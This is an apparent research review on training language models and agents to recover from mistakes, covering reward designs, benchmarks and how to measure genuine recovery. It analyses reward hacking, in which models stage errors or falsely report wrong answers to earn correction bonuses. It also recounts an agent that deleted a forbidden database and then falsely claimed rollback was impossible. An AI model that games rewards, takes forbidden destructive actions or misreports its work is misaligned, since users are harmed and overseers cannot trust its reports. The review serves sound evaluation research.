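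Another experiment kept all the rewards but also credited the judgement with rewards from later attempts. The model then labelled every answer wrong, even the correct ones. Suppose the first answer is right with probability p and a second attempt has a 60% chance of being right. Labelling the first answer right earns an average reward of p, while labelling it wrong earns 1 − p for the judgement plus 0.6 for the new attempt. Labelling it wrong therefore gives more reward whenever p is below 0.8. The model is falsely reporting errors rather than staging them, but the same misplaced credit causes both.

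When only the final output earned a reward, the model instead labeled every answer correct and stopped revising, while its first answers to the training problems kept improving.

The solution was to reward every answer and judgement, but credit each only with its own reward. With this design, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 62.2% of the MATH500 problems at first and 65.2% after revision. An improvement bonus with α at 1 contributed little, since final accuracy was 64.7% without it, and larger bonuses gave no further gain.

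### Training a model to answer objections

Abbasloo and Cheng of Microsoft Research also encountered staged errors. They write that the exploit is "real and has been observed in this codebase", but give no figures for it and don't identify the reward that caused it. Their study is still useful because they designed checks against the exploit.

In the Self-Disagreement method, a model answers a question and then argues against its own answer in a separate context, without seeing the correct answer. Next, it judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is right and gives a final answer. Training doesn't reward the objection, which removes one reason for the model to write a weak one.

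Apart from formatting, the reward has four parts:

- 1 for a right first answer
- 0.4 for an accurate judgement of the objection
- 1 for a right final answer, or 2 if the first answer and the objection were both wrong
- a penalty of 0.5 for giving up a right first answer, or for ending wrong after rejecting a right objection.

Two right answers and an accurate judgement therefore earn 2.4. After a wrong first answer, the model can at best match this total, and only if the objection is also wrong and the model then finds the right answer by itself. If the objection supplies the right answer, the total is 1.4.

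One alternative reward in the study did favour staging. It gave 0.5 for a right first answer and added 0.3 when the model made a correction itself, so two right answers earned 1.9 while a staged correction could earn 2.7. But first-answer accuracy was 70.6%, close to the 71.0% under the main reward. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the result shows that an incentive to stage errors doesn't always produce them. Cho and colleagues' reward for small code-writing models, described in the previous section, also favoured a bad start, yet first attempts were almost as accurate as those of a model trained only on its second attempt.

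Abbasloo and Cheng checked for reward exploitation in three ways. First-answer accuracy did not fall during training, and on the nine benchmarks it rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. The model copied the objection's answer in about 40% of cases, compared with 69% when training rewarded only the first answer. Malformed answers stayed below 2%. These results rule out a collapse like the chart model's, but average accuracy could still rise if the model staged errors on a small share of questions.

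Training raised average accuracy after an objection from 50.0% to 55.9% for Qwen and from 19.9% to 37.8% for Gemma. In a stricter test, the original and trained models received the same first answers, written by the original model, and the same objections from an outside model. Accuracy was still 6 to 14 points higher after training. Staged errors can't have contributed to that gain, because the trained model did not write the first answers.

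Most of the improvement came from keeping answers that were already right. The next table shows how often the final answer was right on 327 questions, each with objections from 17 sources.

| First answer and objection | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right, objection wrong | 53.3% → 88.9% | 25.1% → 89.5% |
| First answer wrong, objection right | 84.1% → 53.3% | 93.2% → 55.4% |
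| Both right | 98.7% → 99.6% | 94.8% → 98.6% |
| Both wrong | 3.5% → 4.3% | 10.1% → 3.8% |

The trained models rejected many more wrong objections than the original models did, but also more right ones. When Abbasloo and Cheng made the original models change their answers as rarely as the trained ones, the original models were still 4 to 12 points less accurate. The trained models had therefore learned something about which objections to accept, rather than just to change their answers less often.

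The last row is the closest to recovery as defined here, because the model has to find a right answer it hasn't been given. Despite the doubled reward for this case, Qwen's rate barely improved and Gemma's fell. Gemma's first answers had also changed, though, so the rows don't compare identical questions. The method mainly teaches a model to choose between two answers and does little to teach it to repair a mistake when both are wrong.

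### Bonuses that require a right final answer

Rewarding a correction only when the final answer is right doesn't prevent staging, because a staged correction also ends in a right answer. SCoRe already imposes this condition, since its bonus is positive only when a wrong answer becomes right. The condition withholds the bonus from corrections that fail, but it doesn't distinguish a mistake the model couldn't avoid from one that training has encouraged.

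The problem is worse inside a single trace, where the first version of a step usually earns no reward of its own. Suppose a right final answer earns 1 and a visible correction adds b. A direct solution that is certain to succeed earns 1. A solution with one staged error earns 1 + b if the model repairs it, which happens with probability ρ, and nothing otherwise. Staging pays when

ρ > 1/(1 + b).

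When b is 0.1, introducing errors raises the model's expected reward if it repairs more than 91% of them. When b is 0.5, the threshold falls to 67%. In the theatre problem, rewriting 398 as 408 would be easy enough for the model's repair rate to exceed both thresholds.

If every correction earns a separate bonus, the number of staged errors can also grow. With b at 0.1 and a 99% chance of repairing each error, one staged error raises the expected reward from 1 to about 1.09, and ten raise it to about 1.81. Limiting the bonus to one correction per trace would remove the incentive to stage more errors but would still reward the first.

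### Reward designs and their loopholes

Developers can change what the reward counts or which tokens receive the credit. The table compares six ways of doing this.

| Design | Effect on the first attempt | Remaining loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Credit each attempt only with its own reward | A right first answer always earns more | The model can repeat its first answer |
| Fix the first attempt and train only the revision | No incentive in either direction | Incentives return if later training covers both attempts |
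| Anchor the first attempt with a reward or a limit on drift | A worse start costs something | A large enough bonus can outweigh the cost |
| Reward only the reflection between attempts | No direct payment for a wrong start | The reflection can solve the problem again without finding the mistake |
| Compare the revision with separate, unrevised answers | A worse start doesn't increase the bonus | A right first answer, copied, earns the bonus too |
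| Penalize spoiling right answers | Little incentive for a wrong start if right first answers also earn reward | The model can refuse to change anything |

Crediting each attempt separately is the simplest protection against staged errors when the two attempts have a clear boundary. However, the first attempt then gets no credit for making a later correction easier, for example by setting out its working clearly. The method is also hard to apply within one trace, because the software would have to separate the tokens of the mistake from those of the correction.

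Holding the first attempt constant makes a linear improvement bonus redundant. If eight revisions follow the same first answer, r₁ is the same for all of them and disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Dividing by the standard deviation then also removes the effect of α. First attempts can still improve indirectly, because the same model writes both the first attempts and the revisions. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the first-attempt score rose from 75.2 to 79.8 even though training applied only to the revisions. The first attempts used for training should include right answers as well as wrong ones, or the model may learn to change every answer.

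Training can anchor the first attempt by rewarding it, as in the chart experiment, or by limiting how far it drifts from the original model's first attempts, as in SCoRe's first stage. A strict limit prevents a collapse but also stops first attempts from improving. A reward allows improvement, but it must exceed what the model could gain from a worse first attempt.

One way to train recovery is to reward only the reflection. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection and tries again. If the new attempt succeeds, training makes the reflection's tokens more probable. The first attempt's tokens receive no credit, so this method doesn't directly reward mistakes, but it doesn't reward accurate first answers either. The reflection could also be a complete new solution that the next attempt copies, which would raise accuracy without teaching the model to locate its mistake.

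When a revision is compared with separate answers to the same problem, the model gains nothing by spoiling its first attempt. The comparison can also show whether revising helps more than trying again. SAM 3's box serves a similar purpose in visual grounding, although it comes from a different model. The comparison rewards good final answers however the model reached them, so it doesn't specifically teach correction.

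Penalties for spoiling right answers address the main source of harm when models revise finished answers, but on their own they favour never changing an answer. Abbasloo and Cheng therefore also penalized the model for rejecting right objections. When they raised that penalty from 0.5 to 2, the share of right answers the model kept fell by 5.3 points, and the share of right objections it accepted rose by 6.5 points. The average of the two rates hardly changed, so the higher penalty made the model more willing to change its answers but no better at deciding when to.

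The simplest option is to leave out the improvement bonus. It added little accuracy in SCoRe or in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, and the best chart model didn't use it in its final stage. The harder problem is then that the model stops correcting and repeats its first answer, which SCoRe set out to prevent. Several of the remedies for staged errors also led to this.

### Outcome reward inside a single trace

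Most reasoning models learn from a reward for the final answer, with no separate reward for corrections. If one trace on the theatre problem calculates 408 immediately and another writes 398 before correcting it to 408, both earn a reward of 1. Outcome reward therefore doesn't directly favor staged errors, but it doesn't penalize them either if the model always corrects them.

How much training reduces a mistake depends on how much the mistake lowers the chance of success. Suppose half of a model's traces contain a certain mistake, and 50% of those end correctly, compared with 90% of the rest. The average is 70%, so the traces with the mistake fall 20 points below it, and training makes the mistake less common. If the model learns to repair the mistake so well that 88% of those traces succeed, they fall only 1 point below the new average of 89%. Better recovery therefore weakens the pressure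 to avoid the mistake, which could let it persist.

Outcome reward could make a slip more common if the slip improved the result. For example, a visible error might trigger a check that also catches other mistakes. If traces with the slip then succeeded more often than traces without it, training would reinforce both the slip and the check. Checking without the slip would work at least as well, but the model might not do this often enough during training to learn it.

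The available evidence suggests that rewarding correction does not produce staged errors. When the chart model was rewarded only for its final attempt, its first attempts still improved, from 75.2 to 81.8. First answers also improved when Jiang and colleagues rewarded only the final output, and when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt. In each case the model tended to give a good first answer and revise it little or not at all. Kang and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning mostly improved the first candidate answers within single traces. None of these experiments counted smaller mistakes that the model made and repaired before its first answer.

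Abbasloo and Cheng raise a related concern, that rewarding only the final answer gives the same reward to a steady solution and to one that abandons a right answer and later recovers it. They report that when a model was trained only for accuracy, the rate at which it gave up right answers when challenged rose from 31.8% to 38.9% during training. But the challenges came after the model had finished its answer, so the result is weak evidence about detours within a trace.

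Most of the direct evidence of staging therefore comes from training that explicitly rewards two attempts, where researchers can score the first answer separately and see it get worse. Staging is also possible under plain outcome reward, but there is much less evidence for it. A bonus for visible corrections would increase the risk, because making and fixing an error would then earn more reward than solving the problem directly, rather than the same amount.

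## Recovering from mistakes in long tasks with tools

Most of the mistakes described so far existed only in text, so a model could repair them by writing something else. An agent, a model that acts through software, can also change files, accounts and bookings. Suppose an agent calculates that the theatre has 398 seats instead of 408 and enters that number in the booking system, so sales stop ten seats early. Writing 17 × 24 = 408 in the trace corrects the calculation, but the agent must also correct the booking system, and someone may need to contact the customers who were turned away. Microsoft (2026) makes the same point about business agents that handle refunds and bookings, whose mistakes create costs and cleanup work.

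The software can also help, because it often reveals a mistake the model would have missed, such as when a program fails its tests or a tap opens the wrong screen. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don't need to be perfect, they need to recover* analysed 1,805 attempts at 99 tasks by eight models. Successful attempts averaged 2.09 errors and failed ones 2.71, so avoiding errors was not the main difference. Successful attempts recovered from 95% of their errors, but this figure is partly circular, since an attempt that never got past its errors would usually have failed. The errors included unknown commands and failed network lookups, which software reports. A mistake that produces no message, such as overwriting the wrong file, is harder to notice.

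### Past errors in the context

A long task also leaves a long record of earlier actions in the model's context. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total experiment, errors in that record made further errors more likely. Adding the right number to a wrong total counted as correct, so the further errors were new mistakes rather than old ones carried forward. The researchers also tested whether accuracy fell because the context got longer or because it contained more mistakes. With a fully correct history, non-reasoning models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors, so length alone can't explain the decline. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not prevent the effect of earlier errors, and only the Qwen3 models trained to reason were unaffected.

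Removing older turns from the context also reduced the effect in a model that did not reason first. This supports the earlier explanation that the Qwen3 reasoning models ignored old answers instead of repairing them. Removing turns works for a running total, which needs only the latest figure, but many tasks depend on older information. Asking models to recheck the total each time helped less. Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context, while Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

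Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that past errors had a similar effect in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These estimates are rough, and they don't show that the earlier errors caused the later ones, because nobody reran the tasks with a corrected history.

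### Starting from another agent's failure

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) describes a benchmark that starts an agent in the state another agent left behind. Letta, a company that develops agents, had GPT-4o mini attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Letta then gave other models the files and command records from the failed attempts. The models averaged 11.2% from these starting points, compared with 26.3% on the original benchmark. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first place to third, while GPT-5, which had scored 20.2% on the original benchmark, came first. A paper on the benchmark, *Recovery-Bench*, also concludes that recovery is distinct from performance on fresh tasks.

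Part of the drop may come from the choice of tasks. GPT-4o mini had failed all the recovery tasks, so they were probably harder than average, and Letta doesn't say whether the original scores cover the same tasks. Comparing different kinds of inherited information avoids this problem. Models did worse with the failed attempt's files and a summary of the attempt than with the files alone, and worst with the full record, so the record seems to have misled them, as the false totals did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

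*AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison using phone tasks. Each agent attempted the same 80 tasks twice, once from the beginning and once from just after the first mistake in a recorded run, usually another agent's. The comparison included only recoverable mistakes.

| Agent | From the beginning | After the first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| MobileRun | 78.8% | 67.5% |
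| Mobile-Agent-v3-7B | 58.8% | 38.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 56.3% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 51.3% | 53.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.5% | 42.5% |

Among these six, GUI-Owl fell from third to last and Gemini Flash 3.8 rose from fifth to second. The last two agents did slightly better after a mistake, perhaps because the earlier agent had already done part of the work. MobileRun is a program that adds reviewing and replanning to Gemini Flash 3.0. Without it, the model scored only 27.5% after a mistake, so the surrounding software can matter as much as the model.

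Reasoning before each action did not reliably help models recover. It raised GPT-5.6 Terra's success after a mistake from 27.5% to 45.0% but lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's from 30.0% to 17.5%. Lim and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps only if the model has been trained to reason on graphical interfaces. Their fuller results weaken this explanation, because reasoning also lowered the success of GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, from a family they count as trained this way, from 40% to 30%. Qwen3-VL-32B's problem was not specific to recovery, since reasoning lowered its success on fresh tasks even more, from 36.3% to 11.3%.

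The best remedy depended on when the mistake happened. In a larger set of 312 cases, returning the agent to the state before the mistake raised success by 8.8 points when the mistake came after at most three steps, but by only 3.4 points when it came after seven or more. Lim and colleagues also left the mistake in place and chose the agent's next action. After early mistakes, an action taken from a successful recovery worked no better than one from a failed recovery, but after late mistakes it worked 5.9 points better.

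Rankings can hide how rarely recovery succeeds. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 of Recovery-Bench's failed states with three GPT-5.6 models and found success rates between 1.4% and 8.3%. The model didn't follow the required protocol in 487 of the 864 runs, so these rates don't measure recovery alone. But the paper's mathematical argument about rankings doesn't depend on these rates. Suppose one recovery method succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. The first succeeds where the second fails in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of paired trials, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. Methods that succeed 20% and 10% of the time give the same two figures, so a record of which method won can't distinguish good recovery from poor recovery.

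### Noticing a mistake and undoing it

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, measured noticing a mistake and recovering from it separately on desktop tasks. GPT-5.1 recognised the mistake immediately after taking over in 33.9% of cases. It completed 16.5% of the tasks when it took over one step after the mistake and 11.2% when it took over five steps after. Pairing it with Jedi-7B, a model that turns plans into actions on the screen, barely changed recognition (34.6%) but raised completion to 44.2% and 29.1% respectively. Much of GPT-5.1's difficulty was therefore in carrying out the repair.

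An agent can also make the screen look right without undoing the mistake, for instance if a changed settings file is not visible. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, designed a test for such hidden changes:

1. They recorded a successful run and checked that replaying its actions always worked.
2. They returned to a point in the run and let the agent go off course.
3. They gave the agent a chance to restore the earlier state.
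4. They replayed the rest of the successful run from wherever the agent ended up.

A restoration counted only if the replay completed the task and the restored screen matched the original. Without an instruction to go back, EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average. Telling agents to restore it raised the rate by about 18 percentage points on average, with smaller gains for agents specialised in computer use. Low restoration rates don't prove that agents fail to recover, because an agent can sometimes fix a mistake without returning to the earlier state.

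Trying to return to an earlier state had mixed effects on success in whole tasks. The success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. With only two runs per setting, these differences could be due to chance, but the two agents whose success rates fell were also poor at restoring earlier states. In one failure, a terminal window covered the restored screen, and the agent acted as if a font menu were still open.

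### GUI-Reflection: building mistakes from successful runs

Training data for these agents mostly shows tasks going well. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) found in *GUI-Reflection* that ordinary training on screen tasks can weaken the skills needed for recovery. An 8-billion-parameter model recognised 51% of failed actions before this training and 22% after it. When the researchers added exercises in checking actions, undoing them and trying again, the figure rose to 94%.

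They then created mistakes from successful runs in two ways. One was to change the goal. If the agent opened the Wi-Fi settings and the new goal is to turn on Bluetooth, that action becomes a mistake, and a language model writes a next step in which the agent recognises it and goes back. The other was to insert an action that does nothing, such as tapping a heading. In the next step, the agent notes that the screen hasn't changed and continues with the original action. In both cases, the agent learns to write the response to the mistake, not the mistake itself.

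In the online stage, the agent attempts tasks in phone apps, and a language model finds the first wrong step in each failed run. The method keeps the steps before that error and adds two kinds of examples: the action the agent should have taken, and a repair that starts from the screen the mistake produced. The agent trains on these examples and tries again, so the new data reflects the mistakes it currently makes, as in DAgger.

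| Training | Success on harder tasks |
|---|---|
| No constructed mistakes, online learning from successful runs only | 14.6% |
| Constructed mistakes added | 23.6% |
| Online corrections also added | 34.7% |

Training on constructed mistakes clearly helped. The further gain from online corrections is harder to interpret, because some of those examples teach the agent to avoid the mistake rather than recover from it.

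The constructed mistakes are also unusually easy to notice and undo. They are visible on the next screen, and the method assumes that pressing Back restores the previous one. Bu and colleagues examined three training sets, including GUI-Reflection's, and found that most of the mistakes could be identified immediately, whereas agents' real mistakes often became apparent only several steps later. In their training experiment, using examples of recovery from agents' mistakes instead of human mistakes raised success on desktop tasks from 16.1% to 18.8%.

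Too much recovery data can make an agent perform worse. Bu and colleagues got the best results when recovery data made up 10% of the training set, and at 30% the agent did worse than with none. Lim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained a small model only on states that followed a mistake. Its recovery rate rose from 21.5% to 30.8%, but its success rate on fresh tasks fell from 20.0% to 18.5%. Training on a mixture of data raised recovery to 26.2% and success on fresh tasks to 27.7%.

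### ReSeek: rewarding an accurate judgement of progress

*ReSeek* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each search, the agent writes "yes" or "no" to say whether the result is useful. After a "no", it must search again, and the method leaves the rejected result out of the context for the next action.

The agent earns a reward if its judgement of whether the retrieved text is useful matches a label, and a penalty if it doesn't. A separate model produces the label by scoring how closely the text relates to the correct answer, and the threshold for "useful" is 0.7. This can undervalue an intermediate finding. In one example, the agent had to find the birth date of the creator of a television show, and its first search returned only his name, Loren Bouchard. The agent rightly judged this useful and searched for his birth date, but the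 first result might get a low score because it didn't contain the date.

The agent gets the same reward for a correct "no" as for a correct "yes", so it gets no bonus for searching badly and then recovering. But the rewards add up, so the agent could still gain by making extra searches that are easy to reject, although a limit of four turns restricts this.

Across eight sets of questions, the 7-billion-parameter agent answered 37.7% correctly and the 3-billion-parameter agent 31.2%, compared with 34.6% and 28.8% for the best rival method at each size. Without the scoring model, the smaller agent's accuracy fell to 25.9%. A simple check for whether the text contained the answer raised it to 30.1%, so most of the benefit didn't require a sophisticated label.

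ReSeek's accuracy kept rising as the turn limit rose from one to four, while the rival methods gained little after two. This is consistent with better recovery, but extra searches can also help when no earlier search was a mistake. On questions about invented people and works, which a model can't answer from memory, the larger agent scored only 6.1%. Search is also a favourable setting for recovery, because it changes nothing outside the agent's context and the agent can completely undo a bad search by ignoring the result.

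### When to repair, ask or stop

When an action has outside effects, the agent has to decide whether to attempt a repair alone. Let p be the chance that the repair works, H the extra harm if it fails, and c the cost of asking the user first. If asking would prevent that harm, the agent should go ahead alone only when

(1 − p)H < c.

Making actions reversible reduces the agent's need to ask questions. Suppose a repair has a 95% chance of working, a failed repair would waste an hour of the user's time, and answering a question takes a minute. The expected loss from going ahead without asking is three minutes, so the agent should ask. If a backup reduces the time lost in a failure to five minutes, the expected loss is 15 seconds and the agent should proceed.

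The calculation is only as accurate as the agent's estimate of p. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies the ways agents fail at delegated work, which include rating their own output too favourably and asking for needless confirmation. An agent that overrates its repairs will ask too rarely. If an agent cannot tell what it has changed, stopping is usually safer than experimenting, because further actions may destroy what someone else would need to restore the data.

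An agent may need to tell the user about a mistake even after repairing it. In the theatre example, raising the limit to 408 reopens sales but doesn't help the customers who were turned away. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) points out that users have fewer chances to intervene before an action takes effect when agents work without input at each step. Reporting the mistake promptly may then give the user their first chance to limit the damage.

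An agent's report of its mistake also has to be accurate. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes an agent that deleted a user's database despite an instruction not to touch anything, then told the user that a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data. An agent in this position should state what it deleted and which recovery methods it has tried, and present anything else as a guess.

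The benchmarks in this section measure whether agents notice or repair mistakes, not whether they disclose them. But an agent can only disclose a mistake it has noticed, and GPT-5.1 recognised only about a third of the mistakes in Bu and colleagues' test when it took over. Telling it to report every mistake would not have helped with the rest unless it noticed them later.

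## How to measure genuine recovery

An agent can finish its task without repairing a mistake it made. *SecondChance* (2026) restarted agents from 129 points where something had already gone wrong. In AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, 40 of the 84 successful runs left the original error in place. Similarly, a reasoning model can give the correct answer of 1,050 euros while its trace still contains the wrong number of theatre seats, 398. Measuring recovery therefore requires checking more than the final result. The procedure below has five parts, each of which prevents a particular misreading.

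1. Collect the model's own errors as well as planted ones, and verify that each is a mistake. Otherwise the test may credit recoveries from mistakes that never happened, or cover only mistakes the model would rarely make.
2. Score noticing, locating, repairing and finishing separately. Otherwise a right answer can pass for a repair.
3. Compare continuing from the error with restarting just before it and with a fresh attempt of equal length. Otherwise a lucky new solution can pass for a repair.
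4. Include correct steps. Otherwise a model that revises everything looks good.
5. Remove or replace the correcting sentence and generate the rest again. Otherwise a sentence that only announces a correction gets credit for it.

Published studies have run versions of each part, but none of those described so far combined all five.

### Why a recovery rate cannot stand alone

Suppose model A makes a mistake on 400 of 1,000 problems and fixes 90% of them, while model B makes a mistake on 100 and fixes 60%. Both leave the same number unrepaired:

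400 × (1 − 0.9) = 100 × (1 − 0.6) = 40.

If every unrepaired mistake leads to a wrong answer and nothing else does, both models score 96%. Model A has a much higher recovery rate, but it is no more accurate and has to write 360 repairs, compared with 60 for the other model.

The recovery rate can fall even when a model improves. If model A learned to avoid 300 mistakes that it had always repaired, its figures would match model B's, and its recovery rate would drop from 90% to 60%. Conversely, if training added 300 staged, easily fixed mistakes to model B's reasoning, its rate would rise to 90% but none of its answers would improve. Researchers should therefore publish the number of mistakes and the number left unrepaired along with the rate.

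Giving two models the same mistakes to correct makes the comparison fairer, but it can't replace testing each model on its own mistakes. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, supervised training made a model better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts but worse at correcting its own.

### Establishing that a mistake occurred

Kim and colleagues built a test from models' own errors. They chose 131 MATH500 questions that each of five models had answered both correctly and incorrectly across 32 attempts. They cut one of each model's wrong answers at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length, and generated 32 continuations from each point. Every model had solved every question at least once, so a failure to recover was unlikely to mean that the question was too hard for it. But the first 10% of a wrong answer may contain no mistake to fix.

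One way to find the mistake is to stop the model after each step and make it answer immediately. *Drop the Act* (2026) used this method and reports two cases of apparent self-correction on school word problems. In one, the model was stopped after calculating that a javelin would travel 1,200 feet, and it gave that intermediate result as its answer. In the other, it gave 80, a number from the question, because it had not yet set up the equation. Neither early answer shows a mistake in the reasoning trace.

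A verified mistake should be a written statement that is false or does not follow from what came before. A program can check arithmetic, but a person or a model with a reference solution has to check other steps.

A test can plant an error at a known position in a model's reasoning, but the planted text should not state a final answer. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers kept a small Qwen model's own correct steps and added a wrong answer at the end. The model followed the wrong answer in 69% of cases, close to the 63% measured when it had not written the reasoning. A test whose planted text ends with an answer may therefore measure whether the model copies that answer rather than whether it detects a faulty step.

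The test should also record the kind of error, because some kinds leave more evidence of the correct value. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) predicted that models would recover most often from copying errors, less often from calculation errors and least often from errors that later text repeats. If a trace miscopies 24 seats per row as 42, the question still shows the right number. If it wrongly writes 398 and then uses that number in two more lines, most of the nearby text supports the mistake.

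### Scoring the four acts

A model can correct an error and still fail to complete the task, so its rank can depend on which of the two is measured. When *SecondChance* gave models a repair plan for a set of customer-service tasks, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 26% of the errors but never completed a recovery. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B corrected only 8% but completed recovery from 5%. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents that recovered completely from an error finished more tasks, but agents that recovered partially did about as well as those that did not recover.

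Scoring each step of recovery separately shows where it fails. Suppose a model makes 100 verified mistakes, notices 50, locates 40 of those, repairs 36 and finishes correctly after 27 of the repairs. Its overall recovery rate is 27%. Noticing is its main weakness, because it notices only 50% of its mistakes but succeeds at each later step in 75% to 90% of the cases that reach it.

Evaluators also need to label how the model reached a right answer. In the theatre problem, after 398 appears in the trace, the possibilities include the following.

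| What the trace does next | Answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Says line 1 is wrong, writes 408 and uses it | 1,050 | Recovery |
| Says line 1 is wrong, writes 408, then uses 340 | 1,020 | Repair without finishing |
| Solves the problem again without mentioning line 1 | 1,050 | New solution |
| Uses 408 later without comment | 1,050 | Silent correction |
| Makes a second slip that cancels the first | 1,050 | Accident |

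Four of the five answers are right, but only the first row contains all four acts. The third and fourth rows still describe useful abilities, so they should be counted separately from the failures. The fourth row also covers answers written after the trace, which R1-Distill models often got right despite a planted error in the trace.

### Continuing, restarting and trying again

A model that reaches the right answer after a mistake may have solved the problem again instead of correcting the mistake. To test for this, researchers can take a trace with a verified mistake and generate many endings under three conditions. In the first, the model continues the trace with the mistake included. In the second, it continues from just before the mistake. In the third, it starts from the question alone. The model gets the same number of new tokens in each condition.

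The comparison has to use the same problems throughout, because mistakes are more common on hard problems and the model's average accuracy would be too high a standard. The table shows how to interpret example success rates.

| From the error | From just before it | Fresh attempt | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 72% | 45% | The mistake does little lasting harm |
| 45% | 72% | 45% | Continuing works no better than starting again |
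| 20% | 72% | 45% | The mistake still misleads the model |
| 70% | 72% | 71% | The test can't separate repair from a new solution |

Even the first row doesn't prove that the model repaired the mistake, because the model could have ignored it. Telling the two apart requires the labels in the previous table. When the errors are the model's own, the second column also reflects how often the model repeats the same mistake.

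Several studies have run parts of this comparison. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took Qwen3-4B's failed traces on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and generated 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced points. It also generated fresh attempts from the question. In the printed examples, the model often succeeded from early points, but its success rate fell sharply at a later point and stayed low. The points were not matched to verified mistakes, so the drop suggests where recovery became difficult but doesn't identify the cause.

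*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compared continuing with restarting, given the same additional budget. The table shows how many solved trials a model lost on average by always continuing or always restarting, so lower is better.

| Model | Always continue | Always restart |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9.74 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.14 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 | 1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.24 | 3.14 |

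Restarting worked better for two models, and continuing worked better for the other two. These results concern how to spend computation and don't establish whether a model repaired a particular error, but they show why success after continuing should be compared with success after restarting.

*Resample the Answer* (2026) compared continuing from a failed state with restarting, in puzzle solvers that repeatedly refine a draft answer and an internal state. After 16 retries, the two methods did not differ significantly. After 64, continuing solved 98% of the failed Sudoku puzzles and restarting solved 96%. On another puzzle set, continuing solved 45% of the failures and restarting solved 54%. Most of the apparent recoveries therefore did not depend on anything the solver kept from its failed attempt. These solvers don't write reasoning traces, so the result may not apply to models that do.

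The number of continuations also affects the result. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) restarted failed traces from the last valid step and called a failure recoverable if at least one new continuation succeeded. This is a reasonable test of whether a solution was still possible, but a poor measure of reliability. If each continuation has a 20% chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed 83% of the time, while a majority will succeed only 1% of the time. For this reason, von Recum and colleagues relied mainly on the majority criterion. Average success rates avoid the problem because they don't depend on the number of continuations.

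### Including correct steps

Suppose a model flags 90% of wrong steps and 40% of correct ones. It would score 90% on a test made up only of wrong steps, but in 1,000 steps of which 50 are wrong, it would flag 45 wrong steps and 380 correct ones. The test should therefore also interrupt traces at correct steps, matched to the wrong ones for position and difficulty, and count how often the model changes them. Harmless edits, such as those in von Recum and colleagues' test, can show whether the interruption itself triggers a change.

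Abbasloo and Cheng combined both kinds of case in a single figure, using questions where exactly one of the model's first answer and an objection to it was right. They divided the odds that the model kept a right answer by the odds that it kept a wrong one. A model that was equally likely to keep right and wrong answers would score 1, regardless of how often it kept its answers overall.

Before training, Qwen3-8B kept 53.3% of its right answers and 15.9% of its wrong ones, which gives

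(0.533/0.467) ÷ (0.159/0.841) ≈ 6.0.

After training with Abbasloo and Cheng's method, the ratio was 9.1. After training with SCoRe, it was still 6.0, which suggests that SCoRe had not made the model better at judging objections. Each version faced objections to its own first answers, so the questions in each group differed. When Abbasloo and Cheng gave every version the same answers and objections, their method still did better. The same ratio would work for steps in a trace, although none of the studies described here used it that way.

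### Testing whether the correction changed the answer

A sentence such as "wait, line 1 is wrong" may cause a repair, or it may describe one that the model would have made anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers can remove the sentence and see what changes. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to do this for any sentence in a trace.

1. Generate 100 endings that keep the sentence.
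2. Cut the trace just before the sentence and generate 100 endings from there, so that the model writes a new sentence in its place.
3. From the second group, keep only endings whose new sentence differs enough in meaning from the original.
4. Compare the final answers in the two groups.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. Sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty, a category that includes backtracking, changed final answers more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. This is some of the best evidence that backtracking can matter, but it covers only 20 traces, and they note that they did not formally examine error correction.

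Their measure also doesn't show whether a sentence helped. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are:

importance = Σ q(a) ln[q(a)/p(a)],

where p(a) is the probability of answer a with the original sentence and q(a) is its probability with a different one. Suppose an answer can only be right or wrong, and the model is right 50% of the time without the sentence. If the sentence raises this to 80%, its importance is 0.22. If the sentence lowers it to 20%, its importance is also 0.22. A test of recovery should use the change in accuracy instead.

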